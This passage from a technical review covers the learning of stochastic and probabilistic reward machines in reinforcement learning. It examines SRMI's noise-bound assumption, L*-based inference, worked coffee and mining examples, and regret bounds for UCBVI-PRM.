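SRMI separates two situations only if a single output cannot fit the rewards from both. This requires two rewards that differ by more than $2\epsilon_c$. Assumption 1 of Corazza and colleagues rules out situations that differ in their means but never produce such a pair. Let the outputs of the true machine have the ranges $[a_1, b_1], \dots, [a_n, b_n]$, and let $\epsilon_c$ be half the width of the widest one. Then for any two outputs $D_i$ and $D_j$,

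$$\max(b_i, b_j) - \min(a_i, a_j) \le 2\epsilon_c \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[D_i] = \mathbb{E}[D_j]$$

In words, if two ranges fit together into an interval of width $2\epsilon_c$, their means must be equal. The table applies this to five pairs of outputs, with uniform distributions wherever the reward is random:

| Ranges | $\epsilon_c$ | Width of both together | $2\epsilon_c$ | Assumption 1 |
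|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 and 0.9 to 1.3 (Mining) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | holds |
| 0.9 to 1.1 and 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | holds |
| 0.1 to 0.9 and 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | holds, since the means are equal |
| 0.1 to 0.2 and 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | fails |
| exactly 0 and exactly 0.3, with a spread of 0.4 elsewhere | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | fails |

The assumption can hold even when the two outputs' ranges overlap. If both ranges are $2\epsilon_c$ wide and have different centres, their combined range is wider than $2\epsilon_c$, so the assumption holds. With symmetric noise, it can fail only if at least one range is narrower than $2\epsilon_c$.

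In the last row, neither reward is random. Suppose Mining had a depot that paid exactly 0.3 for a lost tool and 0 to an agent without one. An output of 0.15 is within 0.2 of both rewards, so the smallest machine has no state that records the tool. The agent expects 0.15 from any visit to the depot and has no reason to look for the tool. The random prices at the market cause this error at the depot because SRMI uses one noise bound for the whole task. A separate bound for each label would fix this case.

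The assumption can also fail without causing an error. If the machine needs two separate states for some other reason, SRMI estimates their outputs separately and can get both right. Corazza and colleagues are convinced that a large class of practical problems meets the assumption, but they do not survey such problems. The assumption is most doubtful for tasks that combine one very noisy reward with several small exact ones.

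Even if the assumption holds, the agent may wait a long time for the evidence. Take two uniform outputs of width $2\epsilon_c$ whose means differ by $g$, where $g$ is at most $2\epsilon_c$. One reward from each differs by more than $2\epsilon_c$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{g}{2\epsilon_c}\right)^2$$

For gold and platinum this is about 3%, and for the second row of the table it is 12.5%. After ten sales of each ore, there is still a 24% chance that no two prices are more than 0.4 apart. Until the agent sees two prices that far apart, a machine with one state for both ores fits all its experience.

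### The convergence theorem

If Assumption 1 holds and the agent always has some chance of taking a random action, SRMI converges in the limit to a machine that is equivalent in expectation to the true one (Theorem 1). An optimal policy for the learned machine is then also optimal for the true one (Lemma 1).

The proof first shows that SRMI eventually settles on one structure. Random actions let the agent repeat, infinitely often, every trajectory possible within an episode, so it eventually finds any counterexample that exists. SRMI drops a structure only if no shift of its outputs can fit $X$. Since $X$ only grows, no shift can fit it later either, and SRMI never returns to that structure. The true machine fits every trace, so the search never goes beyond its size. There are only finitely many structures up to that size, so SRMI must eventually stop switching between them.

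Suppose that a transition in this final structure received rewards from two distributions with different means. By Assumption 1, their ranges do not fit into an interval of width $2\epsilon_c$. The agent would eventually see two rewards too far apart for a single output, and SRMI would have to change the structure again, which is impossible because the structure is final. All rewards on one transition therefore have the same mean. As the agent collects more of them, the smallest and largest approach the ends of the range, and the midrange approaches the mean.

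This last step works only if SRMI keeps recomputing its outputs, which it does only after a counterexample. If $\epsilon_c$ is exact, counterexamples never stop completely, because the midrange of the widest output is always slightly off and a price close to one end of the range can still fall outside the accepted interval.

But the published algorithm also resets the Q-tables after every counterexample. If implemented as written, it would repeatedly erase the agent's policy, though at longer and longer intervals, and the policy would never settle permanently. Keeping the tables when only the outputs have changed fixes this, since Q-learning converges from any starting values. JIRP already has a similar feature, which copies tables between equivalent states of the old and new hypotheses.

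### How long an episode has to be

The guarantee also needs episodes long enough to expose a wrong structure. If the environment has $|M|$ states and the true machine has $|T|$, a sufficient length is

$$2^{|M|+1}\,(|T|+1) - 1$$

For 16 environment states, as in a 4 by 4 grid, and five machine states, this is $2^{17} \times 6 - 1 = 786{,}431$ steps.

Xu and colleagues derived this figure for JIRP, and Corazza and colleagues reuse it. The derivation uses one deterministic automaton for the true machine and one for the hypothesis. Each accepts the traces that are possible in the environment and whose rewards match those of its machine. By a standard theorem, two such automata with $m$ and $n$ states either accept the same sequences or disagree on one of length at most $m + n - 1$.

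The large number comes from making the environment deterministic. A label such as ∅ is usually not enough to identify the agent's field, so the automaton has to track the set of fields where the agent could be. There are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ such sets. Each machine contributes six states, its own five and one for wrong rewards, which gives $65{,}536 \times (6 + 6) - 1 = 786{,}431$.

This is a worst case because most tasks never produce more than a few of these sets. If every label reveals the agent's next field, only 17 sets can occur (16 single fields and the empty set), and the same calculation gives $17 \times 12 - 1 = 203$ steps. In experiments, JIRP also learned optimal policies on the OfficeWorld grid with episodes of 1,000 steps, although the formula gives more than $10^{33}$ steps for the grid's 108 fields.

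The formula covers only the length of an episode. Neither paper gives a bound on the number of episodes, so an agent can't tell whether its current hypothesis is the final one.

### The Mining and Harvest experiments

Corazza and colleagues compared SRMI with the replay baseline and JIRP in two worlds, with 10 independent runs per algorithm. They scored each algorithm by its total reward per episode, averaged over the last 100 episodes.

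In Mining, the runs lasted up to 3 million steps, and the baseline replayed 20 traces per counterexample. JIRP timed out while trying larger and larger machines. SRMI reached a reward of about 1 faster than the baseline did, and the paper describes this reward as optimal. However, the reward does not show whether SRMI learned to tell the ores apart. Any delivery earns 1 or 1.1 on average, so a machine with a single state for both ores would do about as well.

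In the other world, Harvest, the agent has to plant, water, harvest and sell a crop, in that order. The environment switches at random between good, medium and bad states, and its state at harvest time determines the mean reward for selling the crop. The reward for a sale can be between 1.6 and 2.4, and the penalty for breaking the cycle is between 0.8 and 1.2. The labelling function returns the complete transition, so the agent has to pick out the relevant events without a user's help.

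SRMI learned the optimal policy in Harvest within the 25,000 steps plotted. JIRP timed out again. The baseline needed only five samples per trajectory but got stuck collecting them. From each state, one successor has probability 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each. Even the most likely outcome of a fixed plan of 20 actions therefore occurs only about 1% of the time ($0.8^{20}$), and collecting five samples of it takes more than 400 attempts on average. Corazza and colleagues chose Harvest to show this weakness, so the result is weak evidence of how the baseline performs in environments where replay is easy.

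Corazza and colleagues also ran all three algorithms in both worlds without noise, and the algorithms did equally well. This control makes it very likely that noise caused the failures of JIRP and the baseline. They conclude from the noise-free Mining runs that SRMI has no runtime penalty, but their plots count steps in the environment, not computing time. The computer had 1.5 TB of memory, and they do not report how much the solver used.

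SRMI also clearly outperformed two methods based on neural networks. One was a double deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that uses a second network to reduce overestimates. Its input was the last 200 labels. The other was a hierarchical method that had more information about the task than SRMI, because it took its subgoals from the true reward machine, which SRMI had to learn.

The published code, *Stochastic Reward Machines*, includes scripts to run SRMI (under the name S-JIRP), the baseline and JIRP in both worlds, with and without noise.

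### When the noise bound is wrong

These tasks are small, with true machines of five states in Mining and six in Harvest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that searching with a SAT solver does not scale to large problems even without noise. JIRP can use its merging heuristic instead, but Corazza and colleagues present no equivalent for noisy rewards.

SRMI also depends on a good value for $\epsilon_c$, and the experiments do not test what happens if the user gets it wrong. In Mining, where the correct value is 0.2, one can work out the effects:

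| $\epsilon_c$ | Effect |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Platinum sales at 0.95 and 1.25 on the same route contradict each other, and no machine fits |
| 0.2 | SRMI can separate all the situations that matter |
| 0.25 | One output of 1.05 fits every price of both ores, so SRMI need not separate them |
| 0.65 | One state fits everything, and the agent expects 0.65 from any visit to the market |

A bound that is too large can also stop the estimates from improving. With $\epsilon_c = 0.3$, any output between 1.0 and 1.2 for platinum is consistent with every possible price. Once every output in the hypothesis is consistent with all possible rewards, the agent finds no more counterexamples, and SRMI never recomputes the outputs. A user who adds a safety margin to a sensor's tolerance may therefore lose the guarantee. Recomputing the outputs at regular intervals would prevent this failure, but not the merging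 of the two ores.

Some noise is unbounded. Gaussian noise, for example, occasionally produces very large errors, so the agent will eventually see one that exceeds $\epsilon_c$, however large $\epsilon_c$ is. A single outlier can make the search fail. If a platinum sale that usually brings 1.1 once returns 3, and $X$ also contains an ordinary sale with the same labels, no machine of any size fits both. $X$ never discards a trace, so the search fails from then on, as it does in JIRP.

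A mistake in the labels has the same effect. Xu et al. and Corazza et al. both define the labelling function so that each step has exactly one label, which does not account for detection errors. If the detector misses the equipment once, a label sequence that usually earns 0 earns 1.1. A systematic error in the rewards, however, causes no contradiction. If a faulty meter adds 0.1 to every sale, SRMI learns the inflated prices.

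## Probabilistic reward machines, which change state at random

In a stochastic reward machine, the rewards for two deliveries are drawn separately, so the first never helps to predict the second. In practice, one piece of bad luck often affects several deliveries. If a faulty coffee machine spoils a whole pot, for example, every cup from that pot is bad. A probabilistic reward machine can express this because it changes state at random and stays in the new state until another transition.

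*Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Dohmen, Topper and colleagues, 2021) gives the definition that later work builds on. It is a revised version of the preprint by Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, and appeared in 2022 at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning.

### Weak coffee

A probabilistic reward machine is a tuple $(V, v_I, 2^{\mathcal{P}}, \Gamma, \tau, \sigma)$. The machine states, the start state and the labels are the same as before. $\Gamma$ is a finite set of numbers, the possible rewards, and the two tables are now

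$$\tau : V \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \times V \to [0,1] \qquad\qquad \sigma : V \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \times V \to \Gamma$$

When the machine is in state $v$ and reads label $\ell$, it moves to state $v'$ with probability $\tau(v,\ell,v')$ and outputs the reward $\sigma(v,\ell,v')$. If each state and label have only one possible next state, this is an ordinary deterministic reward machine.

The paper's example is the coffee task in OfficeWorld, with a coffee machine that malfunctions 10% of the time and makes weak coffee. The office rejects weak coffee, so the agent earns 0 for it instead of 1. With C for "coffee picked up" and O for "office reached", the main transitions are:

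| Machine state | On C | On O |
|---|---|---|
| no coffee | to "good coffee" with probability 0.9, to "weak coffee" with probability 0.1; reward 0 | no change, reward 0 |
| good coffee | no change, reward 0 | task over, reward 1 |
| weak coffee | no change, reward 0 | task over, reward 0 |

Stepping on a decoration ends the task with a reward of 0. The machine branches when the agent picks up the coffee, but both branches give a reward of 0 at that point. The agent finds out which coffee it has only when it reaches the office.

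This task doesn't need random state changes. The episode ends at the first delivery, so the agent can't use what the delivery reveals. A stochastic reward machine with a single state for "has coffee" that outputs 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise gives the same rewards with the same probabilities.

### Two cups from one pot

Probabilistic and stochastic reward machines differ when the agent serves two cups from the same pot. Suppose the pot is good with probability 0.9, and the office accepts both cups if it is good and rejects both if it is weak. A probabilistic reward machine represents this by branching once, when the agent picks up the pot. A stochastic reward machine has to draw the two rewards independently, so the best it can do is output 1 with probability 0.9 for each cup.

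| Rewards for the two cups | One pot | Independent cups |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Each cup has a mean of 0.9 in both columns. But if the first cup is rejected, the second is certain to fail with one pot, while with independent cups it still has a 90% chance of success.

Now let the agent fetch a new pot at any time for a cost of 0.3, with no discounting. After the first cup, its options for the second are worth:

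| First cup | Keep the pot | Fetch a new pot | Keep the pot, according to the independent machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepted | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| rejected | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

An agent that plans with the independent machine always keeps the pot and earns $0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8$ on average. The best policy fetches a new pot after a rejection and earns $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 1.86$. The gap is small because only one cup remains after the first. With ten cups, the best policy earns about 9.86, against 9 for an agent that never changes pots.

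Corazza and colleagues proved that stochastic reward machines with equal means lead to the same optimal policy. Their lemma covers only machines with deterministic state changes, so the two-cup task doesn't contradict it. In those machines, the labels determine the distribution of every future reward, so using past rewards can't improve a policy. With one pot, the first reward is the only evidence about the second.

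### Converting one kind of machine into the other

Any stochastic reward machine whose outputs take finitely many values can be converted exactly into a probabilistic reward machine. In a probabilistic reward machine, the two states and the label determine the reward $\sigma(v,\ell,v')$, so a transition with several possible rewards needs several next states. The designer splits the target state into one copy per reward and gives each copy the probability of its reward. In Mining, the prices are continuous, so the designer has to round them first. With rounding to the nearest 0.01, the end state $v_T$ needs 52 copies, one for each price from 0.80 to 1.30 and one for 0, and the machine grows from five states to 56.

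The opposite conversion, from a probabilistic reward machine to a stochastic one, has two requirements. First, given the labels, past rewards must not help to predict future ones, which rules out the two-cup task. Second, the label sequences must fall into finitely many classes, with every sequence in a class leading to the same distribution of future rewards. The second requirement fails if good coffee has a 10% chance of going off at each step without the agent noticing, because a delivery after $n$ steps then succeeds with probability $0.9^n$. A probabilistic reward machine needs only a few states for this task ("fresh", "off" and the end of the task), but a stochastic one needs a separate state for every $n$.

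*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) defines a machine in which both state changes and rewards are random, with a separate reward distribution for each combination of machine state and label. Such a machine could describe a pot of uncertain quality and a price that varies from cup to cup.

A designer can also move the randomness into the environment by making the quality of the pot part of the environment state. Dohmen and colleagues give a construction that turns an environment with $m$ states and a suitable probabilistic machine with $n$ states into an environment with $mn$ states and a deterministic machine with up to about $2^n$. Their theorem gives only an upper bound for this construction, so it does not support their conclusion that avoiding probabilistic machines requires an exponential increase in size. If the labels may include the probabilistic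 machine's state, a deterministic machine with a single state is enough, because the reward then depends only on the current step.

There is also a mismatch between the paper's machines and the rewards its theorems cover. Dohmen and colleagues describe the true rewards by a function $R$ that assigns a distribution to each label sequence. A machine $H$ encodes $R$ if, for all labels and rewards,

$$P_H(\ell_1 \dots \ell_n,\; r_1 \dots r_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} R(\ell_1 \dots \ell_k)(r_k)$$

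The product on the right treats the rewards as independent once the labels are known. For the labels C, O, O and the rewards 0, 1, 0, the one-pot machine gives probability 0, while the product is $1 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The theorems therefore don't cover the two-cup task, even though random state changes matter most in tasks of this kind.

### Whether the agent sees the machine state

An agent can work out the state of a deterministic reward machine from the labels, but it may not know which state a probabilistic one has moved to.

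If the agent does see the machine state, the product process is an ordinary MDP. Its transition probability is $p(s' \mid s,a)\,\tau(v,\ell,v')$, and QRM needs only one change. The target for each machine state $v$ becomes an average over the possible next states:

$$\sum_{v'} \tau(v,\ell,v')\left[\sigma(v,\ell,v') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{v'}(s',a')\right]$$

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (2024) uses an average of this kind for planning, with a separate value for each pair of machine state and observation, and derives a regret bound from it.

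In the coffee task, seeing the machine state means knowing that the coffee is weak before anyone tastes it. That is realistic if the coffee machine has a warning light. Without one, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent gets only incomplete evidence about the state. The best it can do is to keep a machine-state belief $b$, which gives the probability of each machine state. After a label $\ell$ and a reward $r$, the new belief is

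$$b'(v') \;\propto\; \sum_{v\,:\,\sigma(v,\ell,v') = r} b(v)\,\tau(v,\ell,v')$$

scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. After picking up the pot, the agent believes with probability 0.9 that it is good. An accepted cup raises this to 1, and a rejected cup lowers it to 0.

The assumption changes what a policy can achieve. An agent that sees the machine state replaces a weak pot before it serves the first cup:

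| What the agent uses | Average reward in the two-cup task |
|---|---|
| The independent machine | 1.80 |
| Past rewards | 1.86 |
| The true machine state | 1.97 |

An agent trained in a simulator that reveals the machine state may therefore learn a policy that it cannot carry out in a real office.

In some tasks, the agent can follow the machine exactly by watching the rewards. Dohmen and colleagues call a machine reward-deterministic if the possible next states after any given state and label all come with different rewards, which makes this possible. The weak-coffee machine doesn't have this property, because picking up good or weak coffee gives the same reward of 0. An equivalent machine does, because it postpones the branch until the office. For two cups, it has an "untested pot" state that leads to "known good" on a reward of 1 and to "known weak" on a reward of 0. Q-learning on the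 pairs of environment state and machine state can then find the policy worth 1.86.

No finite machine of this kind exists for the task in which coffee can spoil without the agent noticing, because the agent's belief that the coffee is still fresh is $0.9^n$ after $n$ steps, and each value implies a different chance of success. The agent needs to plan with beliefs or accept an approximation.

### The $L^*$ algorithm

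*Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* states that probabilistic reward machines are hard to design and modify by hand. Dohmen and colleagues learn them with a version of $L^*$, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning finite-state machines.

$L^*$ assumes a teacher who knows the correct machine and answers two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the machine accepts a particular sequence. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete hypothesis, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a sequence on which it is wrong.

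The learner records the answers in an observation table. The rows are histories, and the columns are possible continuations. Two histories with identical rows look like the same machine state. Suppose the machine accepts sequences with an even number of visits to the market, and the only labels are {M} and ∅. With a single column, for the empty continuation, the table is:

| History | Accepted? |
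|---|---|
| empty | yes |
| ∅ | yes |
| {M} | no |
| {M}, ∅ | no |
| {M}, {M} | yes |

The learner starts with the empty history and extends it by each label. The extension by ∅ has the same answer as the empty history, so it needs no new state. The extension by {M} has a different answer, so the learner adds a second state and extends {M} by each label too. Both of these extensions match existing rows, so the table is closed. The teacher confirms the resulting two-state hypothesis.

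The table must also be consistent, meaning that if two histories have identical rows, adding the same label to both gives identical rows again. If it doesn't, the learner has wrongly treated the two histories as one state, so it adds a column that separates them. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner adds it and all its prefixes as rows and repeats the checks.

Researchers had already used such methods for non-random rewards. Gaon and Brafman combined $L^*$ with Q-learning, and *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) also learned the reward function through active queries. *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) handled systems with random outputs by replacing the yes-or-no answer with a distribution over outputs, estimated from repeated tests. This method, which Dohmen and colleagues later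 adapted, requires that a history of inputs and outputs always identifies the current state. The corresponding condition for reward machines is reward-determinism.

### When two histories differ

In the version for rewards, each row is a history of labels and rewards, and each column ends in a label. Each cell records how often each reward followed. For the weak-coffee task, the cell in the row "coffee picked up, reward 0" and the column {O} might contain 91 rewards of 1 and 9 rewards of 0.

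Two rows almost never have identical counts, even if they belong to the same state. The algorithm therefore applies a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. Suppose one cell contains $N$ observations and the other $N'$, and a reward has frequency $f$ in one and $f'$ in the other. The cells differ if

$$|f - f'| > \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{C}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N'}}\right)$$

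for at least one reward. Dohmen and colleagues suggest $C = 1/M^3$, where $M$ is the number of samples so far, so the test becomes stricter as the data grow. Cells without any data never count as different.

In the two-cup task, the algorithm has to find out whether an accepted first cup and a rejected one lead to different states. Suppose it has 1,000 samples in total, including 200 pots from which the agent served both cups. The first cup was accepted 180 times and rejected 20 times. The second cup was then accepted every time in the first group and never in the second, so the frequencies differ by 1. The threshold is

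$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2 \times 10^9)}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{180}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{20}}\right) \approx 3.27 \times 0.298 \approx 0.98$$

The test barely separates the two histories. With half as many pots, the threshold would be 1.38, but two frequencies can differ by at most 1. Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. To separate success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the agent needs about 5,750 observations of each, even if it samples nothing else.

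The test also makes it harder to sort histories into states. A history with little data is compatible with almost every other history, so it may match two that differ from each other. The algorithm therefore assigns each history to the compatible one with the most data, and builds the machine's states from these representatives.

### Exploration in place of a teacher

An agent in OfficeWorld has no teacher who knows the reward machine, so it has to produce each sequence of labels by acting, for example by walking to the coffee machine and then to the office. Dohmen and colleagues turn each membership query into a small reinforcement learning task. For a query with $n$ labels, they build a chain of $n+1$ states that gives a reward of 1 each time the agent produces the next label in the sequence. The agent uses Q-learning to learn how to produce the full sequence. Meanwhile, the algorithm records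 the environment's rewards and adds every prefix of every episode to the table.

The chain can steer the agent towards the labels in the query, but it cannot influence random outcomes. If the query concerns a rejected first cup, only one pot in ten provides an answer. The chain also ignores wrong labels instead of restarting, so an agent that takes a detour between the coffee machine and the office still collects all its rewards, even though its label sequence doesn't match the query. Discounting discourages such detours but does not prevent them.

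For an equivalence query, the algorithm builds a hypothesis from the table and runs Q-learning with it in the real environment. In the hypothesis, transitions with too few observations lead to a special failure state. A sequence of labels and rewards that the agent encounters is a counterexample if it is impossible under the hypothesis or leads to the failure state. If a fixed number of rounds produces no counterexample, the algorithm stops.

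This check can miss a wrong probability. Suppose the office accepts 95% of cups from a good pot and 40% from a weak one. A hypothesis that ignores the pot still allows every sequence of acceptances and rejections. If the table has too little data to distinguish the pots, the algorithm can stop with that hypothesis.

As printed, the pseudocode also does not use the information that reward-determinism provides. After each real step, it draws the hypothesis's next state at random, without using the real reward, so the agent's copy of the machine may move to "known weak" just after the office has accepted a cup. Choosing the next state whose reward matches the real one would fix this.

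The agent also has to try the actions that distinguish one machine from another. If it fetches a new pot after every cup, the one-pot machine and the independent machine predict the same data. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, analyse this problem for environments where the history determines the hidden state. They proved that if two models make the same predictions about everything a policy can produce, the odds between them never change, however much data the policy collects. In one of their examples, the policy visits every state of the true model, but the data it collects gives no evidence about which model is right.

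They also developed an algorithm that takes two models and a policy and either certifies that the data cannot separate the models or returns the missing experiment. Its answers matched a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs of models tested. In the two-cup task, the missing experiment is to serve a second cup from the same pot. An agent that explores at random will eventually do this, but one that follows a fixed routine may not.

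### Conditions for convergence

Dohmen and colleagues prove convergence in the limit when the true machine has $k$ states and episodes last at least $k^2 + 1$ steps. If the environment can produce every label sequence, the hypotheses converge with probability 1 to the true machine or an equivalent one. Otherwise, they converge to a machine that behaves correctly on the sequences that can occur, which is enough to find the best policy.

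The proof uses a convergence result from Tappler and colleagues that assumes random testing. To approximate random testing, each query starts with a very low learning rate, so the agent explores almost at random for a long time. The theorem describes an infinite sequence of hypotheses, but the printed algorithm stops at the first one that passes its check.

The borrowed result also requires that an equivalent reward-deterministic machine exist, because the algorithm always outputs a machine of this kind. The theorem's wording omits this condition. The example of coffee that goes off unnoticed satisfies the theorem's stated conditions, but no finite reward-deterministic machine describes it, so the algorithm has no correct machine to converge to.

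The episode length is also too short for many environments. For a machine with four states, the formula $k^2 + 1$ gives 17 steps. If the office is 20 steps from the coffee machine, no episode of that length contains a delivery, and the agent never receives a reward. The formula makes sense if the agent can produce any label at any time. In a grid world, the length must also depend on the size of the grid.

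### Experiments

Dohmen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical and tested it only on small examples. In the weak-coffee task, the algorithm learned a machine with four states: no coffee, coffee, and one end state for each final reward. It estimated the chance of a reward of 1 at the office as 0.91, close to the true 0.9. The learned machine branches at the office instead of at the coffee machine, so it is reward-deterministic and smaller than the original. But a stochastic reward machine can also express this task, so the result does not show that the algorithm can learn a lasting effect like the bad pot.

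On other small examples, the algorithm consistently learned the machine in less than a minute on an ordinary laptop. The running time grew exponentially with the number of machine states but linearly with the number of transitions. The paper does not compare the algorithm with other learning methods.

The type of label strongly affected how well the algorithm learned in larger environments. When labels described the agent's actions, the agent could produce any of them at any time, and a larger environment hardly affected learning. When labels depended on the agent's position, a larger environment could make some of them very rare, and the algorithm then struggled to learn the correct machine. If a history had no data, the algorithm could not distinguish an impossible history from one the agent had not reached yet. Dohmen and colleagues suggest adding an oracle that identifies which label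 sequences are possible, but this would restore part of the teacher's role, which exploration was meant to replace.

Better query methods could reduce the effort needed for learning. *Active model learning of stochastic reactive systems (extended version)* (2024) improved the method of Tappler and colleagues and extended it to stochastic Mealy machines, which, like reward machines, produce outputs on their transitions. The changes reduced the learning effort by up to an order of magnitude, though the systems the method learns are not reward functions in a reinforcement learning task.

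### Finitely many rewards or a known noise bound

$L^*$ needs a finite set of possible rewards in advance, because it counts how often each one occurs. SRMI, the constraint-solving method for stochastic reward machines, accepts continuous rewards but needs the noise bound $\epsilon_c$ in advance.

SRMI fails on the weak-coffee task. Deliveries earn 0 or 1, so $\epsilon_c$ is 0.5. A single-state machine that always outputs 0.5 fits all the data, because 0.5 is within $\epsilon_c$ of every reward in the task. The agent would never learn that it needs coffee before it goes to the office. The task violates Assumption 1 of Corazza and colleagues, because a constant reward of 0 and a random reward of 0 or 1 fit into the same interval but have different means. $L^*$ separates the two cases by how often each reward occurs, since a delivery without coffee never earns 1.

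In Mining, SRMI has the advantage, because $L^*$ can use the continuous prices only after rounding. With prices rounded to the nearest 0.1, each price's frequency differs by at most 0.125 between gold and platinum, so the Hoeffding test needs about 3,500 sales of each ore to tell them apart. Rounding to the nearest 0.01 spreads the sales over more prices and raises this to about 120,000. SRMI needs only two prices more than 0.4 apart, which usually occur within ten sales of each ore.

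SRMI learns from whatever episodes QRM produces, while $L^*$ sends the agent back to particular histories until it has enough samples. This takes a lot of interaction if the histories are long or depend on luck. But $L^*$ can learn that past rewards matter, because its histories include them. SRMI's machines change state only on labels, so in the two-cup task they cannot record that the first cup was rejected, however much data the agent collects.

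## How much experience is needed when the machine is known

The convergence guarantees for QRM, SRMI and $L^*$ hold only in the limit, so they don't bound the number of steps an agent needs. Such bounds are possible when the agent already has the right reward machine. The usual measure is regret, the total reward an agent loses while it learns.

### Regret

Suppose every episode lasts $H$ steps and the agent plays $K$ episodes, which makes $T = HK$ steps. Let $J^*$ be the expected total reward of the best policy in one episode, without discounting, and $J^{\pi_k}$ that of the agent's policy in episode $k$. Then

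$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(J^* - J^{\pi_k}\right)$$

If the best policy earns 0.6 per episode and the agent's first three policies earn 0, 0.3 and 0.5, its regret so far is $0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1$.

An upper bound on regret guarantees that, with high probability, a particular algorithm's regret will not exceed the bound on any problem of a given size. A lower bound means that, for every algorithm, there is some problem of that size on which its regret is at least the bound. If the two bounds match, no other algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

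The upper bounds below grow with $\sqrt{T}$. Four times as many steps then only double the total loss, so the loss per step halves.

### Paying for every machine state

Let $O$ be the number of environment states (called observations in this literature), $A$ the number of actions and $Q$ the number of machine states. A standard algorithm on the product process estimates separate transition probabilities for each of the $QOA$ combinations.

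A rough calculation gives the agent's loss. After $N$ visits to a combination, the error of its estimate is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. If the agent spreads $T$ steps evenly over $M$ combinations, then $N = T/M$, so it loses about $\sqrt{M/T}$ per step and $\sqrt{MT}$ in total. With $M = QOA$, the loss contains a factor of $\sqrt{Q}$.

An agent that knows the machine can avoid this factor, because only the environment's transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ are unknown. As in QRM, the agent can use each step to learn about every machine state, so $M = OA$ is enough.

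### UCBVI-PRM

Lin and Zhang turn this idea into an algorithm, UCBVI-PRM, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*. It builds on UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), an algorithm for ordinary MDPs. The agent knows the probabilistic reward machine and always sees which state the machine is in.

The running example is a warehouse robot that has to fetch and deliver an item. When the robot reaches the pickup point, the item is ready with probability 0.8. Otherwise the machine stays in "no item" and the robot has to wait. The delivery point is free with probability 0.9, and a successful delivery earns a reward of 1. On a 4 by 4 grid with five actions and three machine states, the agent has to estimate 80 distributions instead of 240.

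Each episode goes through four steps:

1. Estimate $p(s' \mid s,a)$ as the fraction of visits to $(s,a)$ that led to $s'$, whatever the machine state was.
2. Combine this estimate with the known machine to get a model of the product process.
3. Compute values backwards from the last step of the episode, adding a bonus to the reward of each pair of environment state and action. The bonus is large for pairs with few visits, and pairs without any visits get the highest possible value, $H$.
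4. Play the policy that looks best in this model and record the new transitions.

The bonus makes the agent optimistic. An action it has rarely tried looks good until the data show otherwise, so the agent tries it. The proof requires a bonus large enough that the computed values almost never fall below the true ones, but a bonus that is too large wastes steps on exploration.

The improvement over UCBVI is in how the bonus measures uncertainty. Let $J(s',v')$ be the computed value of being in $s'$ with the machine in $v'$. UCBVI-PRM first averages over the machine's random move:

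$$W(v,s,a,s') = \sum_{v'} \tau(v,\ell,v')\, J(s',v'), \qquad \ell = L(s,a,s')$$

The main part of the bonus is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\,\iota\,\operatorname{Var}_{s'}\!\big[W(v,s,a,s')\big]}{N(s,a)}}, \qquad \iota = \ln\frac{6QOAT}{\rho}$$

where $N(s,a)$ counts the visits, $\rho$ is the accepted probability of failure, and the variance runs over the estimated next environment states. Three further terms cover small samples, errors in the estimated rewards and errors in $W$ itself.

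Suppose the robot waits at the pickup point, where the action "stay" always works. It gets the item four times out of five, and the next value is 0.8 with the item and 0.5 without it. This value has a standard deviation of 0.12, and a standard algorithm adds a bonus for that spread. UCBVI-PRM uses the known probabilities to compute the expected value, $W = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.74$. Since the robot always stays where it is, $W$ has no variance, and the main part of the bonus is zero.

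### When the bound takes hold

Lin and Zhang prove that, with probability at least $1-\rho$,

$$\text{Regret}(K) \le 72\,\iota\sqrt{HOAT} + 2500\,H^2O^2A^{3/2}\,\iota^2 + 4H\sqrt{T\iota}$$

The number of machine states $Q$ appears only inside the logarithm $\iota$, so for large $T$ the regret bound grows as $\sqrt{HOAT}$, up to logarithmic factors. The standard guarantee on the product process grows as $\sqrt{HQOAT}$, which is 3 times larger for a machine with nine states. The earlier guarantee for deterministic machines was $H\sqrt{OAT}$, which is larger than the new bound by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$.

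No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{HOAT}$ by more than logarithmic factors, because a machine with a single state gives a Markovian reward, and this lower bound was already known for ordinary MDPs.

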